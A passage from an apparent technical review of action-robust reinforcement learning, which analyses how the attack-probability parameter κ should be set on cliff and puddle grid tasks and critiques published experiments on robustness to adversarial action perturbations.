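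Chow and colleagues proved that CVaR equals the average cost when an imaginary adversary chooses the worst probabilities it is allowed. With tail fraction τ, the adversary may multiply the probability of any course of events by up to 1/τ, as long as all the probabilities still add up to 1. At τ = 0.1, it can raise the chance of a fall on route A from 2% to 20%, and the average cost is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 113 = 33, the same as before. In a longer task, the limit applies to all the steps combined, so if the adversary makes one event five times as likely, it can at most double the probability of a later one. The adversary in the κ rule has no such combined limit and may intervene at any step.

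Exponential utility has a similar interpretation, but its adversary incurs a penalty for changing the probabilities instead of facing a fixed limit. At λ = 0.02, the adversary's best move is to raise the chance of a fall to 13%. This brings the average cost to 26.1, and subtracting the penalty of 7.1 gives the score of 19.0. Entropic value at risk, which Hau and colleagues also studied, replaces the penalty with a limit that depends on the tail fraction τ, and so links τ to λ. For route A at τ = 0.1, it corresponds to λ = 0.049 and gives a cost of 86.5, compared with 33 under conditional value at risk.

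The next table compares the settings at which the agent switches from A to B. The first column of results uses the original 2% chance of a fall, and the second uses 0.1%. For κ, we assume that attacks cause all the falls and that the agent records the actions it actually carried out.

| Setting | What it measures | Switch to B at 2% | Switch to B at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail fraction τ | Share of outcomes that count | Below 0.5 | Below 0.025 |
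| Exponent λ | Extra weight on high costs | Above 0.013 | Above 0.055 |
| Ratio η₋/η₊ | Extra weight on bad surprises | Above 2.04 | Above 42 |
| Limit on falls, always the same route | Accepted accident rate | Below 0.02 | Below 0.001 |
| Shield threshold, one decision | Accepted risk per decision | Below 0.02 | Below 0.001 |
| κ | Chance that an attacker takes over | Above 0.04 | Above 0.04 |

For τ, λ, the ratio and κ, the agent switches when it values route A as if the chance of a fall were 4%. A designer can therefore translate between these settings for a single choice. But when falls become 20 times rarer, the switching point for τ drops by a factor of 20, while the one for λ rises only about fourfold, so no fixed conversion holds for a whole task. Pessimism over models is even harder to translate, because the effect of β depends on the agent's beliefs, which change as it learns.

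The switching point for κ stays the same because κ replaces the observed attack rate instead of adjusting it. The other parameters all start from the probabilities that the agent has experienced or that its model supplies. Suppose falls happen on 1% of trips in training and the designer expects 4% in use. Setting τ to the ratio of the two rates, 0.25, would give the right average for route A, since CVaR can then make falls four times as likely. If there were no falls in training, no τ would work, because zero times any number is still zero. κ can give weight to an attack that has never happened, as long as the agent knows how bad the resulting action would be.

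Of these parameters, only κ can be checked against an attack rate. Read as a forecast, κ = 0.1 is wrong if attackers take over on 2% of steps. A designer can compare a limit on accidents with the actual number of accidents, but this shows whether the agent obeyed the limit, not whether the limit was correct. No observation could show that τ = 0.1 was the wrong level of caution for someone who cares about the worst tenth of outcomes.

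A correctly matched κ also doesn't make the agent risk-averse. If attacks cause the falls on route A at a rate of 2%, an agent with κ = 0.02 values the route at 15, where lower is better, and takes it because it is the better choice on average. A designer who expects attacks at that rate and also wants to avoid the worst tenth of outcomes needs two settings. With κ = 0.02 for the attacks and τ = 0.1 for risk aversion, route A's value rises to 33, and the agent takes route B.

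## Whether matching the parameter to the attack rate helps

Under the assumptions listed earlier, an agent learns the best possible policy when κ equals the attack rate p, but that result doesn't show how much worse the policy would be with the wrong κ. We can calculate this on the cliff grid because the agent has only three sensible routes, and κ matters mainly by determining which one it takes.

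### What each route costs under attack

Suppose a worst-case attacker takes over with probability p at each step, the agent makes no random moves, and every fall sends it back to the start. If an attack moves the agent off its row, the agent steps back onto it. Each episode is scored by the number of points the agent loses, which is 13 for an undisturbed trip along the edge.

On the edge route, the agent loses 100 points if it is attacked in the start cell and between 102 and 111 points if it is attacked in one of the ten cells directly above the cliff. The losses for those ten cells add up to 1,065 points. An attack in either of the other two cells wastes two moves. An undisturbed agent passes through each cell once, so attacks add about 1,169p points to its expected loss.

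The middle route has the same start cell, but in each of its other 14 cells a single attack only wastes two moves. Two attacks in a row can still push the agent from row 1 into the cliff, which adds about 1,065p². A fall from the top route takes three attacks in a row, which is rare enough to ignore when p is small. The approximate costs are:

- **Edge route:** 13 + 1,169p
- **Middle route:** 15 + 128p + 1,065p²
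- **Top route:** 17 + 132p

The edge and middle routes are equally good when 1,041p = 2 (ignoring the squared term, which is tiny here), so the best route changes at about p = 0.0019. The middle and top routes are equally good when 1,065p² = 2 + 4p, which gives about p = 0.045.

These formulas leave out two effects. After a fall the agent faces the same risks again, and every wasted move gives the attacker another chance. The full equations for the expected costs include both and give thresholds of 0.0019 and 0.0445. The approximations therefore work well for the thresholds but understate the costs at high attack rates. The table uses the full equations.

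| Attack rate p | Edge route | Middle route | Top route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.001 | 14.2 | 15.1 | 17.1 |
| 0.01 | 25.4 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 46 | 36 |

A fully trained Q(κ) agent takes the route that would be best if κ were the attack rate. Any κ between 0.0019 and 0.0445 therefore leads to the middle route. A designer who sets κ to 0.04 when the true rate is 0.002 is wrong by a factor of 20 but loses almost nothing. Agents trained with these two values differ only in what they do after an attacker has pushed them down to the edge, where the more cautious one goes back up and the other continues right.

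Crossing a threshold makes little difference at first. At p = 0.05, just above the upper threshold, the top route is better than the middle route by only about half a point in 25. The designer needs to know roughly which range the attack rate is in, but a mistake near a boundary does little harm.

### Why too little caution usually costs more

At p = 0.01, the middle route is best. An agent with κ = 0.001, ten times too low, walks along the edge and loses 9 points more per episode than on the middle route. An agent with κ = 0.1, ten times too high, takes the top route and loses only 2 points more. At p = 0.1, an agent loses about 10 points more on the middle route than on the top route, and more than 200 points more on the edge route, because it falls twice per episode on average before it reaches the goal.

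Comparing two routes explains the difference. Suppose the safer route takes d extra moves, each of which loses one point, and the shorter route loses Lp more points to attacks, where p is the attack rate. The shorter route is better when p is below d/L. If κ is too low and the agent takes the shorter route when p is above d/L, it scores Lp − d fewer points than it would have on the safer route. If κ is too high and the agent takes the safer route when p is below d/L, it scores d − Lp fewer points than it would have on the shorter one.

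Needless caution loses at most d, the length of the detour, but the loss from too little caution grows with p and can approach L − d. For the edge and middle routes, d is 2 and L is about 1,041, so choosing the middle route by mistake loses at most 2 points per episode, while choosing the edge by mistake can lose hundreds.

Setting κ too high is sometimes worse than setting it too low, though. When p is between 0.0019 and about 0.0038, the middle route is best, but the edge route is less than two points worse. At p = 0.003, for example, an agent with κ = 0.001 does 1.2 points worse than the best route, and one with κ = 0.1 does 2.0 points worse. Below 0.0019, setting κ too low does no harm, because the edge route is best. At p = 0.001, an agent with κ = 0.1 loses about 3 points more than the 14 it would lose on the edge route.

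The asymmetry also reverses when the detour is long compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose the safer route takes 30 extra moves and attacks on the shorter route reduce the score by 40 points times the attack rate. The threshold is then 0.75. Too much caution can lose up to 30 points, and too little can lose at most 10.

Extreme caution can be even worse in tasks where waiting carries no penalty. On the cliff grid, the agent loses a point with every move, so it always has a reason to finish. Shani and colleagues' grid with a barrier gave no such reason, and an agent that accounted for a lot of exploration never tried to reach the goal. Too high a κ could have the same effect on that grid, and the agent would miss the entire reward for the task.

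### The 2018 tests on puddle grids

Klima and colleagues ran three sets of tests in which they trained agents and then attacked them. In each set, they first gave the κ methods the true attack rate, then fixed κ and varied the attack rate. All agents explored at ε = 0.1 during training, and each test lasted 50,000 episodes.

| Tests | Grid | Training episodes | Rates with κ = p | Fixed κ | Rates with fixed κ |
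|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klima and colleagues, first 2018 paper | Puddles, 10 × 10 | 50,000 | 0.001 to 0.9 | 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.2 |
| Klima and colleagues, October 2018 | Puddles, 6 × 6 | 200,000 | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.2 |
| Klima and colleagues, 2019 | Cliff, and puddles, 6 × 6 | 100,000 | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 to 0.2 |

In the first paper, each of the two agents can only move or stay, so an attack reverses one agent's choice. Klima and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs. With κ equal to the attack rate p, Q(κ) earned the most reward at every rate, and Expected SARSA(κ) also beat Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA.

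For attack rates up to 0.2, the plots show costs between 9 and about 31 points per episode. The agent stepped into a puddle in at most about 1.6% of episodes. Each such step loses 1,000 points, so at that rate puddles add 16 points to the average cost, about half of the total. For attack rates up to 0.9, the cost axis extends to 874 points and the puddle axis to 87% of episodes.

At p = 0.001, Q(κ) stepped into puddles more often than some of the standard methods but still earned more reward. A matched setting should do this, because a three-move detour is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three puddle steps per 1,000 episodes, and when attacks are very rare, many detours don't prevent that many. A designer who judged the methods only by puddle steps would have preferred a more cautious agent, even though it earned less reward.

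With a fixed κ, Q(κ) was the best method at only some attack rates. With κ = 0.01, it was the best at rates up to 0.05, and with κ = 0.1, it was the best only at 0.1 and 0.2. Between them, the two settings beat the standard methods at every labelled rate from 0.001 to 0.2, but a designer would need to know whether attacks were nearer to 5% or 10% of steps to choose between them.

Klima and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates inaccurate estimates of the attack rate "within some bounds". The bounds were wide for κ = 0.01, which remained the best choice among the methods compared when the true rate was ten times lower or five times higher than assumed. They were narrower on the low side for κ = 0.1, where at least one method without κ did as well or better when the true rate was half the assumed rate.

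The results also give indirect evidence for matching. At p = 0.01, for example, Q(κ) with κ = 0.01 beat every standard method, while Q(κ) with κ = 0.1 did not. If the standard methods performed about the same in both comparisons, the matched setting must have done better than κ = 0.1. The same reasoning favors the matched setting over κ = 0.1 at all five labelled rates from 0.001 to 0.05, and over κ = 0.01 at rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

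This is the strongest experimental support for matching in the three papers, although Klima and colleagues do not present it that way. The argument gives the direction of each difference but not its size. Nor does it show whether the matched setting is better than a fixed one when both beat the standard methods, as with κ = 0.01 at p = 0.025. In those cases, the two settings may well lead to nearly the same path.

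Training time also mattered, because matching κ to the attack rate is little help to an agent that has not yet learned where the puddles are. In another test, Klima and colleagues trained the methods for only 1,000 to 10,000 episodes and attacked them at rates of 0.01 and 0.1. Q-learning and Q(κ) took longer to perform well than the three SARSA methods, although both κ methods ended up ahead of the standard ones. For the 0.01 rate, the cost axis extends to about 1,000 points, roughly the penalty for stepping into a puddle in every episode.

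The October paper used a harder grid and a larger set of moves. When the two agents could communicate, the results for fixed κ followed the same pattern. Q(κ) with κ = 0.01 beat the standard methods up to an attack rate of 0.05, and with κ = 0.1 it beat them from 0.1 upwards. Since the grid and the number of training episodes were both different, the pattern is less likely to have been an accident of the first grid.

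The advantage was smaller when the agents could not communicate, probably because each agent then guards only against attacks on itself. With κ = 0.01, both κ methods performed about as well as Expected SARSA and much better than Q-learning and SARSA. With κ = 0.1, Expected SARSA(κ) beat all three standard methods.

SARSA was a poor standard of comparison in these tests. Without communication, it often failed to reach the goal. Klima and colleagues plotted only its best runs, roughly the top quarter, and even these did not come close to the κ methods. SARSA's estimates never settled over 300,000 training episodes. Klima and colleagues attribute this mainly to the constant exploration rate and to the high variance of SARSA's updates, which the very large penalty makes worse. Beating SARSA under these conditions is therefore weak evidence for κ, and the κ methods are better judged against Expected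 SARSA.

### The 2019 tests on the cliff and puddle grids

For the 2019 paper, Klima and colleagues trained every method without attacks, tested it at attack rates from 0.001 to 0.2, and averaged the results over ten runs. With κ set equal to the attack rate p, both κ methods clearly beat the standard ones on the puddle grid, and Q(κ) performed best over the whole range. On the cliff grid, the κ methods did well overall, but Expected SARSA or SARSA sometimes performed about as well.

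Klima and colleagues suggest that the cliff grid has too few safe, short paths to distinguish the methods. The route calculation supports this explanation. With κ equal to p, a Q(κ) agent should take only three routes across the seven attack rates labelled on the plot: the edge route at 0.001, the middle route at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025, and the top route at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

Expected SARSA should take the middle route at every attack rate, because it learned with ε = 0.1 and without attacks. That route is the best one at three of the seven rates, so no κ could improve on it there. At 0.001, Q(κ) gains about one point by taking the edge route, and at 0.05 it gains about half a point by taking the top route. The choice of κ should make a large difference only at 0.1 and 0.2.

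The plots make it unclear whether test episodes continued until the agent reached the goal or ended at its first fall. In Klima's thesis, which reports the same tests, the cost labels for the cliff grid run from 14 to 90. Under the stated rules, a Q-learning agent on the edge route would lose more than 1,200 points per episode at p = 0.2, because it would fall more than ten times before reaching the goal. If each episode ended at the first fall, the agent would lose about 97 points, which is much closer to the top label of 90.

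The tests therefore probably ended at the first fall, even though a fall during training sent the agents back to the start. Ending the test there limits the loss from any setting of κ to about 100 points. This hardly affects which route is best, but it makes too low a κ look much less harmful than it would be for a robot that has to keep trying until it arrives.

In the final test, Klima and colleagues fixed κ at 0.1 and varied the attack rate from 0.025 to 0.2. The κ methods beat the standard methods in most cases. They did so throughout on the puddle grid, but on the cliff grid they performed about as well as SARSA, whose results varied a lot between runs. Klima and colleagues conclude that the method still learns a more robust strategy when the designer does not know the attack rate accurately.

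On the cliff grid, this test gives very little evidence about the effect of a wrong κ. An agent with κ = 0.1 takes the top route, which is the best route at seven of the eight labelled attack rates. The exception is 0.025, where the middle route is better by only about 1.5 points. The test would have given nearly the same result if Klima and colleagues had fixed κ at 0.05 or 0.2, so it shows that the grid is insensitive to κ in this range, not that the learning rule works well when κ is wrong.

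The range of attack rates also favors the method. Klima and colleagues chose relatively high rates around κ = 0.1 "to better highlight the robustness" of their methods. In 2018 they tested the same κ at rates down to 0.001, and it was not the best choice at any labelled rate below 0.1. The 2019 paper leaves out most of the range where those problems appeared. It also cuts the puddle penalty to a tenth of its 2018 value and no longer ends the episode when the agent enters a puddle, so the better results at 0.025 and 0.05 don't contradict the earlier ones.

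Q(κ) also did better than Expected SARSA(κ) in the first 2018 tests, and the 2019 paper highlights its performance on the puddle grid. These results fit the earlier point about hedging twice if the agents stopped exploring after training.

### Simulations by Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues tested their model-based algorithm, ARRLC, on the cliff grid and the inverted pendulum. They trained it in a simulator with κ = 0.2 and then replaced its actions at several rates. In some tests the replacement was random, and in others it was always the same harmful action, a step down on the cliff grid or a 0.5-newton push to the left on the pendulum. Each result is an average over 100 episodes of at most 100 steps.

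ARRLC earned much more reward overall than ORLC, an algorithm with a similar structure but no safety parameter. Because the two algorithms are so similar, this is fairly close to a direct comparison of κ = 0.2 with κ = 0. The result agrees with the route table. An agent with κ = 0 walks along the edge, which earns by far the least reward once steps down become common.

Any κ above about 0.045 would have led to the top route, so the cliff results cannot show that 0.2 was a better choice than 0.05. Liu and colleagues did not train ARRLC at other values of κ, so even when the disturbance rate in a test was 0.2 and nominally matched κ, there was no agent with a different κ for comparison.

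The disturbances were also milder than the ones ARRLC prepared for. In the start cell, the worst action is to move right into the cliff, while a forced step down only runs into the boundary. In the cell above the goal, a step down reaches the goal and ends the episode. Setting κ to the rate of forced steps down therefore overstates the threat in these two cells, although it is about right along the cliff edge.

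Random actions are milder still, because they move the agent down only a quarter of the time. By the simple estimate, the top route becomes worthwhile only when random replacements exceed about 17% of steps. Below that rate, ARRLC's top route is up to two points worse than the middle route. ARRLC's large advantage over ORLC makes this easy to miss, because ORLC's edge route becomes worse than the middle route at a replacement rate of only about 0.75%, and worse than the top route at about 1.5%.

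Liu and colleagues also compared ARRLC with the learning rule of Klima and colleagues, again with κ = 0.2 for both, and ARRLC converged faster. This comparison is the closest to an independent rerun of the κ rule on the cliff grid, but it doesn't test whether 0.2 was the right value, because both algorithms used it and only their learning speed was compared.

### What a decisive test would vary

Most of these experiments compare agents that have a κ with agents that don't. They show that some allowance for attacks is better than none, but not that κ should equal p. To test that, researchers need to compare several values of κ at the same attack rate, with everything else held constant.

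In 2019, Klima and colleagues could have directly measured how much performance agents lose when κ differs from the attack rate p, with no extra training. The agents trained without attacks, so their policies depended on κ but not on the attack rate in the later test. Seven values of κ and seven attack rates give 49 combinations, and the paper's matched test covers only the seven in which κ equals p. The same trained agents could have been tested on the other 42.

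The route calculation predicts that, at each attack rate, such a test on the cliff grid should find a nearly flat cost across a wide range of κ that includes the matched value. The cost should usually rise much more steeply when κ is too low than when it is too high. If the lowest cost appeared at a κ outside the matched range, one of the assumptions must have failed. For example, the agent might not have finished learning, or it might have recorded its intended actions instead of the ones it carried out.

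A grid with more routes would be a harder test, since smaller changes in κ would then change the path. Researchers could also vary the penalty for a fall. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 moves the thresholds on the cliff grid from 0.0019 and 0.045 to about 0.0002 and 0.014. At κ = 0.02, the agent would then take the top route instead of the middle route, although the attacks had not changed.

The attacker needs to be designed as carefully as the agent. In the tests by Klima and colleagues, the attacker chooses actions using the agent's own table of action values, so it may miss the most harmful action if those values don't account for later attacks. In an ordinary Q-learning table for the cliff grid, moving down from row 1 to the edge has the same value as moving right, because both are on a shortest path to the goal. An attacker using this table would push the agent left or up, which wastes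 two moves, instead of down to where a second attack could send it over the cliff.

A fairer test would calculate the most harmful attacker for each trained policy separately. On small grids, standard methods can calculate both this attacker and the policy's expected cost exactly, so the results would contain no noise from testing. Repeating the comparison with random failures, and with an attacker who always picks the same action, would show how far the best κ moves when the attack rate is right but the assumed behavior is wrong.

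The reports should give the number of falls as well as the average reward. The puddle results at p = 0.001 suggest that a κ above p may well reduce falls while lowering the average reward. A designer who cares mainly about falls may prefer that. This would be a reason to change the penalty or to use κ to express that preference, but it would not be evidence against matching κ to p as a way to maximize reward.

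Robots controlled by neural networks would need a separate test that includes an attack rate of zero. Tessler and colleagues found that the best κ was above zero even when nothing attacked the robot, so raising κ might help these robots for reasons unrelated to the attack rate. Plotting reward against κ at p = 0 would show how much of the benefit comes from better training. The researchers could then check whether the best κ rises with the attack rate.

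### Later work on related questions

No published study appears to repeat the κ tests with several settings at each attack rate. In 2025, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* still described robustness to changed actions as less explored than other kinds.

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested agents driving a simulated car against a trained adversary, which took one action for every ten by the driving agent, or about 9% of all actions. Agents that had trained with random disturbances were less robust than those that had trained against an adversary. The adversary could force an ordinary agent to crash into a wall. These results suggest that the kind of disturbance used in training matters a great deal, but the test did not vary the attack rate, so it provides no evidence about whether matching the parameter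 to that rate helps.

A different line of work asks the designer for a distance instead of an attack rate. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, study an agent that learns in one environment and prepares for the worst one within a set distance δ of it. They have in mind cases such as a faulty motor that fails more often in use than in training. If an action misfires with probability p₀ in training and all misfires have the same result, the agent prepares for misfire rates up to:

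p₀ + √(δ p₀ (1 − p₀))

With δ = 1, the agent prepares for misfires on up to about 11% of its moves if the misfire rate in training is 1%, and up to about 3.3% if the rate is 0.1%. The designer would therefore have to change δ to keep the same protection, whereas κ = 0.11 means the same thing in both cases. If no misfires occur in training, the agent doesn't prepare for any, however large δ is. Mandal and colleagues measure how closely their algorithm approaches the correct solution for a given δ, so whether it helps to match δ to the attack rate also remains an open question.

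## Choosing a setting when the attack rate is unknown or changes

The designer has to know the attack rate p to match κ to it. Klima and colleagues assume that the agent knows p or can estimate it, but they give no procedure for estimating it. On the cliff grid, a rough estimate is enough if it shows whether p is below 0.0019, between 0.0019 and 0.0445, or above 0.0445, but rare attacks provide little evidence for this.

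### What a quiet log can rule out

Suppose a robot has worked for n steps without an attack. If attacks occur independently at a rate of p per step, the chance of seeing none in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For n above about 30, the bound is very close to 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.001 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 steps without an attack, or 230 trips along the edge route.

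Seeing a few attacks isn't enough to determine which route is better. With three attacks in 3,000 steps, the best estimate of the attack rate is 0.001, but the 95% upper bound is 0.0026 and the lower bound is 0.0003. The edge route is better at the estimated rate, but the middle route is better at the upper bound.

Old data can also mislead the designer if the attack rate changes. Suppose attacks begin at a rate of 0.01 after 3,000 quiet steps. After another 300 steps, the log will contain about three attacks, and the average rate over the whole log will be only 0.0009. The designer could use just the last 300 steps, but an upper bound on the rate from so few steps can never fall below about 0.01.

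### Setting κ to the upper bound

One cautious procedure is to set κ to the current upper bound and lower it as quiet steps accumulate. The designer trains a policy for each of several values of κ in advance, and the robot switches between them. On the cliff grid, it would behave as follows:

| Quiet steps so far | Upper bound, used as κ | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | Top |
| 100 | 0.030 | Middle |
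| 1,000 | 0.0030 | Middle |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | Edge |

The robot moves from the top route to the middle route after 66 steps without an attack, and to the edge route after about 1,575. If there is no attacker, it loses about 220 points in total compared with using the edge route from the start, roughly the same loss as from two falls.

A 95% bound is too low 5% of the time, but on this grid the likely mistakes are small. If the true rate is 0.002, the robot has about a 4% chance of seeing no attacks in 1,575 steps and moving to the edge, where it does only slightly worse than on the middle route. If the true rate is 0.01, the edge route is nine points worse, but the chance of 1,575 steps without an attack is less than one in a million.

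If the attack rate may change, the designer can calculate the bound from only the last 1,600 steps. A single attack then raises the bound to 0.003, and the robot returns to the middle route. If attacks continue at a rate of 0.05, the bound takes more than a thousand steps to reach the level at which the robot switches to the top route. This delay does little harm because the top route is only half a point better at that rate.

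An upper bound suits the cliff grid because the detours are short. Where caution hurts performance more, the designer should measure the loss in trials without attacks. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) did this for agents that guard against tampering with their observations. Without an attacker, the cautious agent did poorly on a 5 × 5 grid but lost no performance when balancing a pole. The paper attributes the poor result to the grid's small size, which makes an error of one cell large, but it did not test this on a bigger grid.

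### Bayesian estimates and sets of models

A Bayesian designer starts with a belief about how likely each attack rate is and updates it as the log grows. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the 95% upper limit after n quiet steps is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as before. The Bayesian approach helps when the designer knows something in advance. If experience with similar robots is equivalent to 1,000 quiet steps, the new robot needs 1,000 fewer quiet steps to reach the same limit.

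The designer could set κ to the average of the belief instead of its upper limit. With the same starting belief, the average is 1/(n + 2), so the robot would move to the edge after about 525 quiet steps. Using the average is roughly right for maximizing expected reward, because at low attack rates each route's expected loss grows almost in proportion to the rate. The upper limit is better for someone who wants protection in case the rate turns out to be high.

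*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) applies Bayesian updating to the agent's whole model of its environment. The agent estimates where each action leads, then plans for the worst model within a distance ψ of that estimate. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose 5% of moves to the right from an edge cell have ended in the cliff, and ψ is 0.2. The worst model moves 10 percentage points from the other outcomes to the fall, so the agent plans for a 15% chance of falling.

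If the falls stop, the estimate drifts towards zero and the chance the agent plans for drops towards 10%. It never drops below 10%, because ψ stays fixed however much data the agent collects. Derman and colleagues keep ψ fixed because recalculating it as the estimate moves would be too difficult. If a designer instead sets κ to the upper bound, the set of worlds shrinks as data accumulates, because κ determines the set.

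The URBE algorithm adds a random amount to each action's value, and this amount tends to shrink as the agent tries the action more often. The agent therefore sometimes tries an action that a purely pessimistic agent would rule out. This could be dangerous on a real robot, because a rarely tried action may be one that sends it off a cliff.

Derman and colleagues first tested URBE on a small task in which a safe action always pays 0.14 and riskier actions pay either 1 or nothing. An adversary set the probability of getting the 1 to 0.001, then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that guarded against every possible probability always took the safe action, although the riskier actions paid far more on average in two of the four periods. URBE was less conservative than that agent, and it also earned more than a similar agent that explored without allowing for an adversary.

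DQN-URBE, a neural-network version for larger tasks, keeps the whole set of models fixed and adds only the exploration bonus. In one test, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a 10 × 10 grid, and each move towards the goal could end the trip in failure. The chance of failure was 0.005 in training, but the agents guarded against 15 values sampled between 0 and 1. If the sampling was uniform, the highest value would be about 0.94 on average, nearly 190 times the training rate.

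The robust agent without the bonus never reached the goal, even at a failure rate of 0.005. DQN-URBE did reach it, and higher failure rates harmed it less than they harmed the agents that ignored model errors. The exploration bonus can therefore make up for a badly chosen uncertainty set, but a narrower set might have worked just as well.

In the third test, which is more relevant to a changing environment, the agents learned to balance a pole, and the researchers lengthened it from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. DQN-URBE learned more slowly at first but recovered much faster after the change, while the robust agent never returned to its best reward. Both agents had fixed sets, so the faster recovery probably came from exploration rather than a better estimate of the danger.

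### Adapting the adversary during training

An algorithm that trains an agent against an adversary can adjust the adversary's strength as the agent learns. Schott and colleagues argue that a fixed strength will often be too high in some places and too low in others. An attack that is too strong can cut off the reward signal or trap the agent in a poor region, while one that is too weak barely changes what happens, so the agent doesn't learn to recover.

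The paper's example is a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from a severe disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible. If there is a slightly longer route that avoids the bridge, strong attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take that route. If the bridge is the only way, attacks must be weak enough for the agent to get across. The start cell of the cliff grid is like a bridge with no alternative, because every route begins there.

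Schott and colleagues therefore limit how much harm an attack may do, and let the attack's size vary from state to state. The designer chooses a share between 0 and 1, and the best policy under attack must still be able to recover that share of the gap between the worst-case return and the undisturbed return. For example, if these returns are −113 and −13 and the share is 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack must be able to reach −53. A neural network estimates how much each attack size would lower the return, and the algorithm uses these estimates to choose the size.

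The share expresses a preference, much like Hurwicz's weight. At 0.6, the agent gives up one point of undisturbed return if doing so improves the worst case by more than about 1.5 points. At 0.5, the worst case only has to improve by more than one point.

Schott and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and attacked its observations instead of its actions. They took a trained controller and trained it further under attack, with three random seeds per setting. Shares between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good results across a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best.

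Controllers trained at one constant attack strength did well at that strength but poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Training with random strengths gave broader protection. The controller with a share of 0.6 did better than both in the main comparison, with and without attacks. In tests with other kinds of attack, controllers trained for a particular strength sometimes slightly outperformed the 0.6 controller at that strength.

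These results support matching when the designer knows how strong the attacks will be, and adapting otherwise. The evidence comes from only one robot and three seeds, and the researchers chose the share of 0.6 after seeing how it performed. They left attacks on the robot's movements for future work, so the method has not yet been tested against the kind of attack that κ describes.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* uses a simpler rule for Tessler's blended version. The adversary's weight starts at 0.1. According to the formula, it rises when the adversary's action is closer to the agent's than it has recently been, and falls when it is further away. This keeps the size of the disturbance fairly steady. (One sentence in the paper describes the opposite rule.)

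On four simulated robots, with five seeds each, the adaptive weight gave better results than a fixed one when the researchers changed the robots' mass and the friction. It also did better than a weight chosen at random, so variation alone does not explain the gain. These tests included no attacks on the robots' actions, so they show that adapting κ can improve training, but not that it finds the right κ for a given attacker.

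Q(κ) has less need for such adjustments, because it never carries out its imagined attacks. Even a high κ does not stop the agent from reaching the goal during training and seeing the reward.

### A different κ in different places

With a single κ for all states, the agent is already more cautious where mistakes do more harm. Raising κ at the cliff edge just because a fall is harmful would count that harm twice. A higher κ is justified at the edge if attacks are more likely there.

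Suppose attacks occur on 10% of steps directly above the cliff and 1% of steps elsewhere. With κ = 0.1 everywhere, the agent takes the top route. With κ set to the correct rate in each place, it takes the middle route. The agent falls from row 1 only if it is attacked there (1%) and then again directly above the cliff (10%), which has a probability of about 0.001 per column. These falls lose about one point per trip on average, so climbing to row 0 isn't worth two extra moves.

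Estimating these rates takes more data than estimating one overall rate. If the designer treats the ten edge cells as one group, it takes about 1,500 visits without an attack, or 150 trips along the edge, to bring the upper bound on the group's attack rate below 0.002. A robot on the middle route never visits those cells, so the designer has to get the evidence elsewhere, for example from a cheap test robot or from knowledge of where an attacker could gain access.

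### Attackers who choose their moment

An intelligent attacker has good reason to wait until an attack will do the most harm. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) tested an attacker that altered the screen images seen by agents playing five Atari games. In Pong, an attack has no effect while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can make the agent miss when the ball is close. The attacker therefore struck only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst. This reduced the agents' scores as much as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks.

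Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, found the same vulnerability in simulated cars turning left across traffic. The dangerous part of the turn lasts only a few seconds. Well-timed attacks on the cars' observations caused collisions in more than 90% of runs in most cases, with no more than three attacks per run.

In the cliff grid, attacks at the same average rate can do much more harm if they are timed well. On the middle route, attacking 1% of steps at random means about 0.15 attacks per episode and lowers the average return by about 1.4 points. If the attacker instead strikes only at the start cell, pushing the agent into the cliff there once in 15% of episodes, the average rate is still 1%, but the attacks now lower the average return by 15 points. Raising κ everywhere in response could send the agent to the top route, which takes two more moves and leaves it just as exposed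 at the start cell.

Sometimes no value of κ matches the attack rate, because κ affects the agent's behavior, which in turn affects the rate. Suppose an attacker strikes once in every ten episodes on average, but only if the agent walks directly above the cliff. The designer would measure an attack rate of about 0.007 on this edge route. An agent trained with κ = 0.007 takes the middle route, where the attack rate is zero, but an agent trained with κ = 0 takes the edge route, where the rate is 0.007 again.

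A robot that follows the upper bound would alternate between the two routes. After about 1,575 quiet steps on the middle route, it would move to the edge, fall within about ten trips on average, and return to the middle. The long quiet period would result from the robot's caution and would not be evidence that the attacker had gone. A κ that varies by state solves this particular problem. With κ = 0.01 in the ten edge cells and 0 elsewhere, the robot stays on the middle route, and the quiet steps there do not lower the estimate for the edge.

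This solution fails if the attacker also changes tactics, for example by learning to push the agent down twice from row 1. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding the best attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem, so an attacker can solve it with standard reinforcement learning. The paper looks for a pair of policies, one for the attacker and one for the agent, where neither side can gain by changing only its own. A designer who expects an adaptive attacker should look for such a pair instead of matching a rate from past attacks. Finding one requires assumptions about what the attacker can do and wants.

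### Limiting the number of attacks

Budget models replace the attack rate with a maximum number of attacks and let the attacker choose when to use them. *ACReL* (2021) trained an adversary with a limited budget for disturbing an agent's moves near lava. In one episode, the adversary used much of its budget early and saved the rest until the agent had to pass close to the lava, then pushed the agent right next to it.

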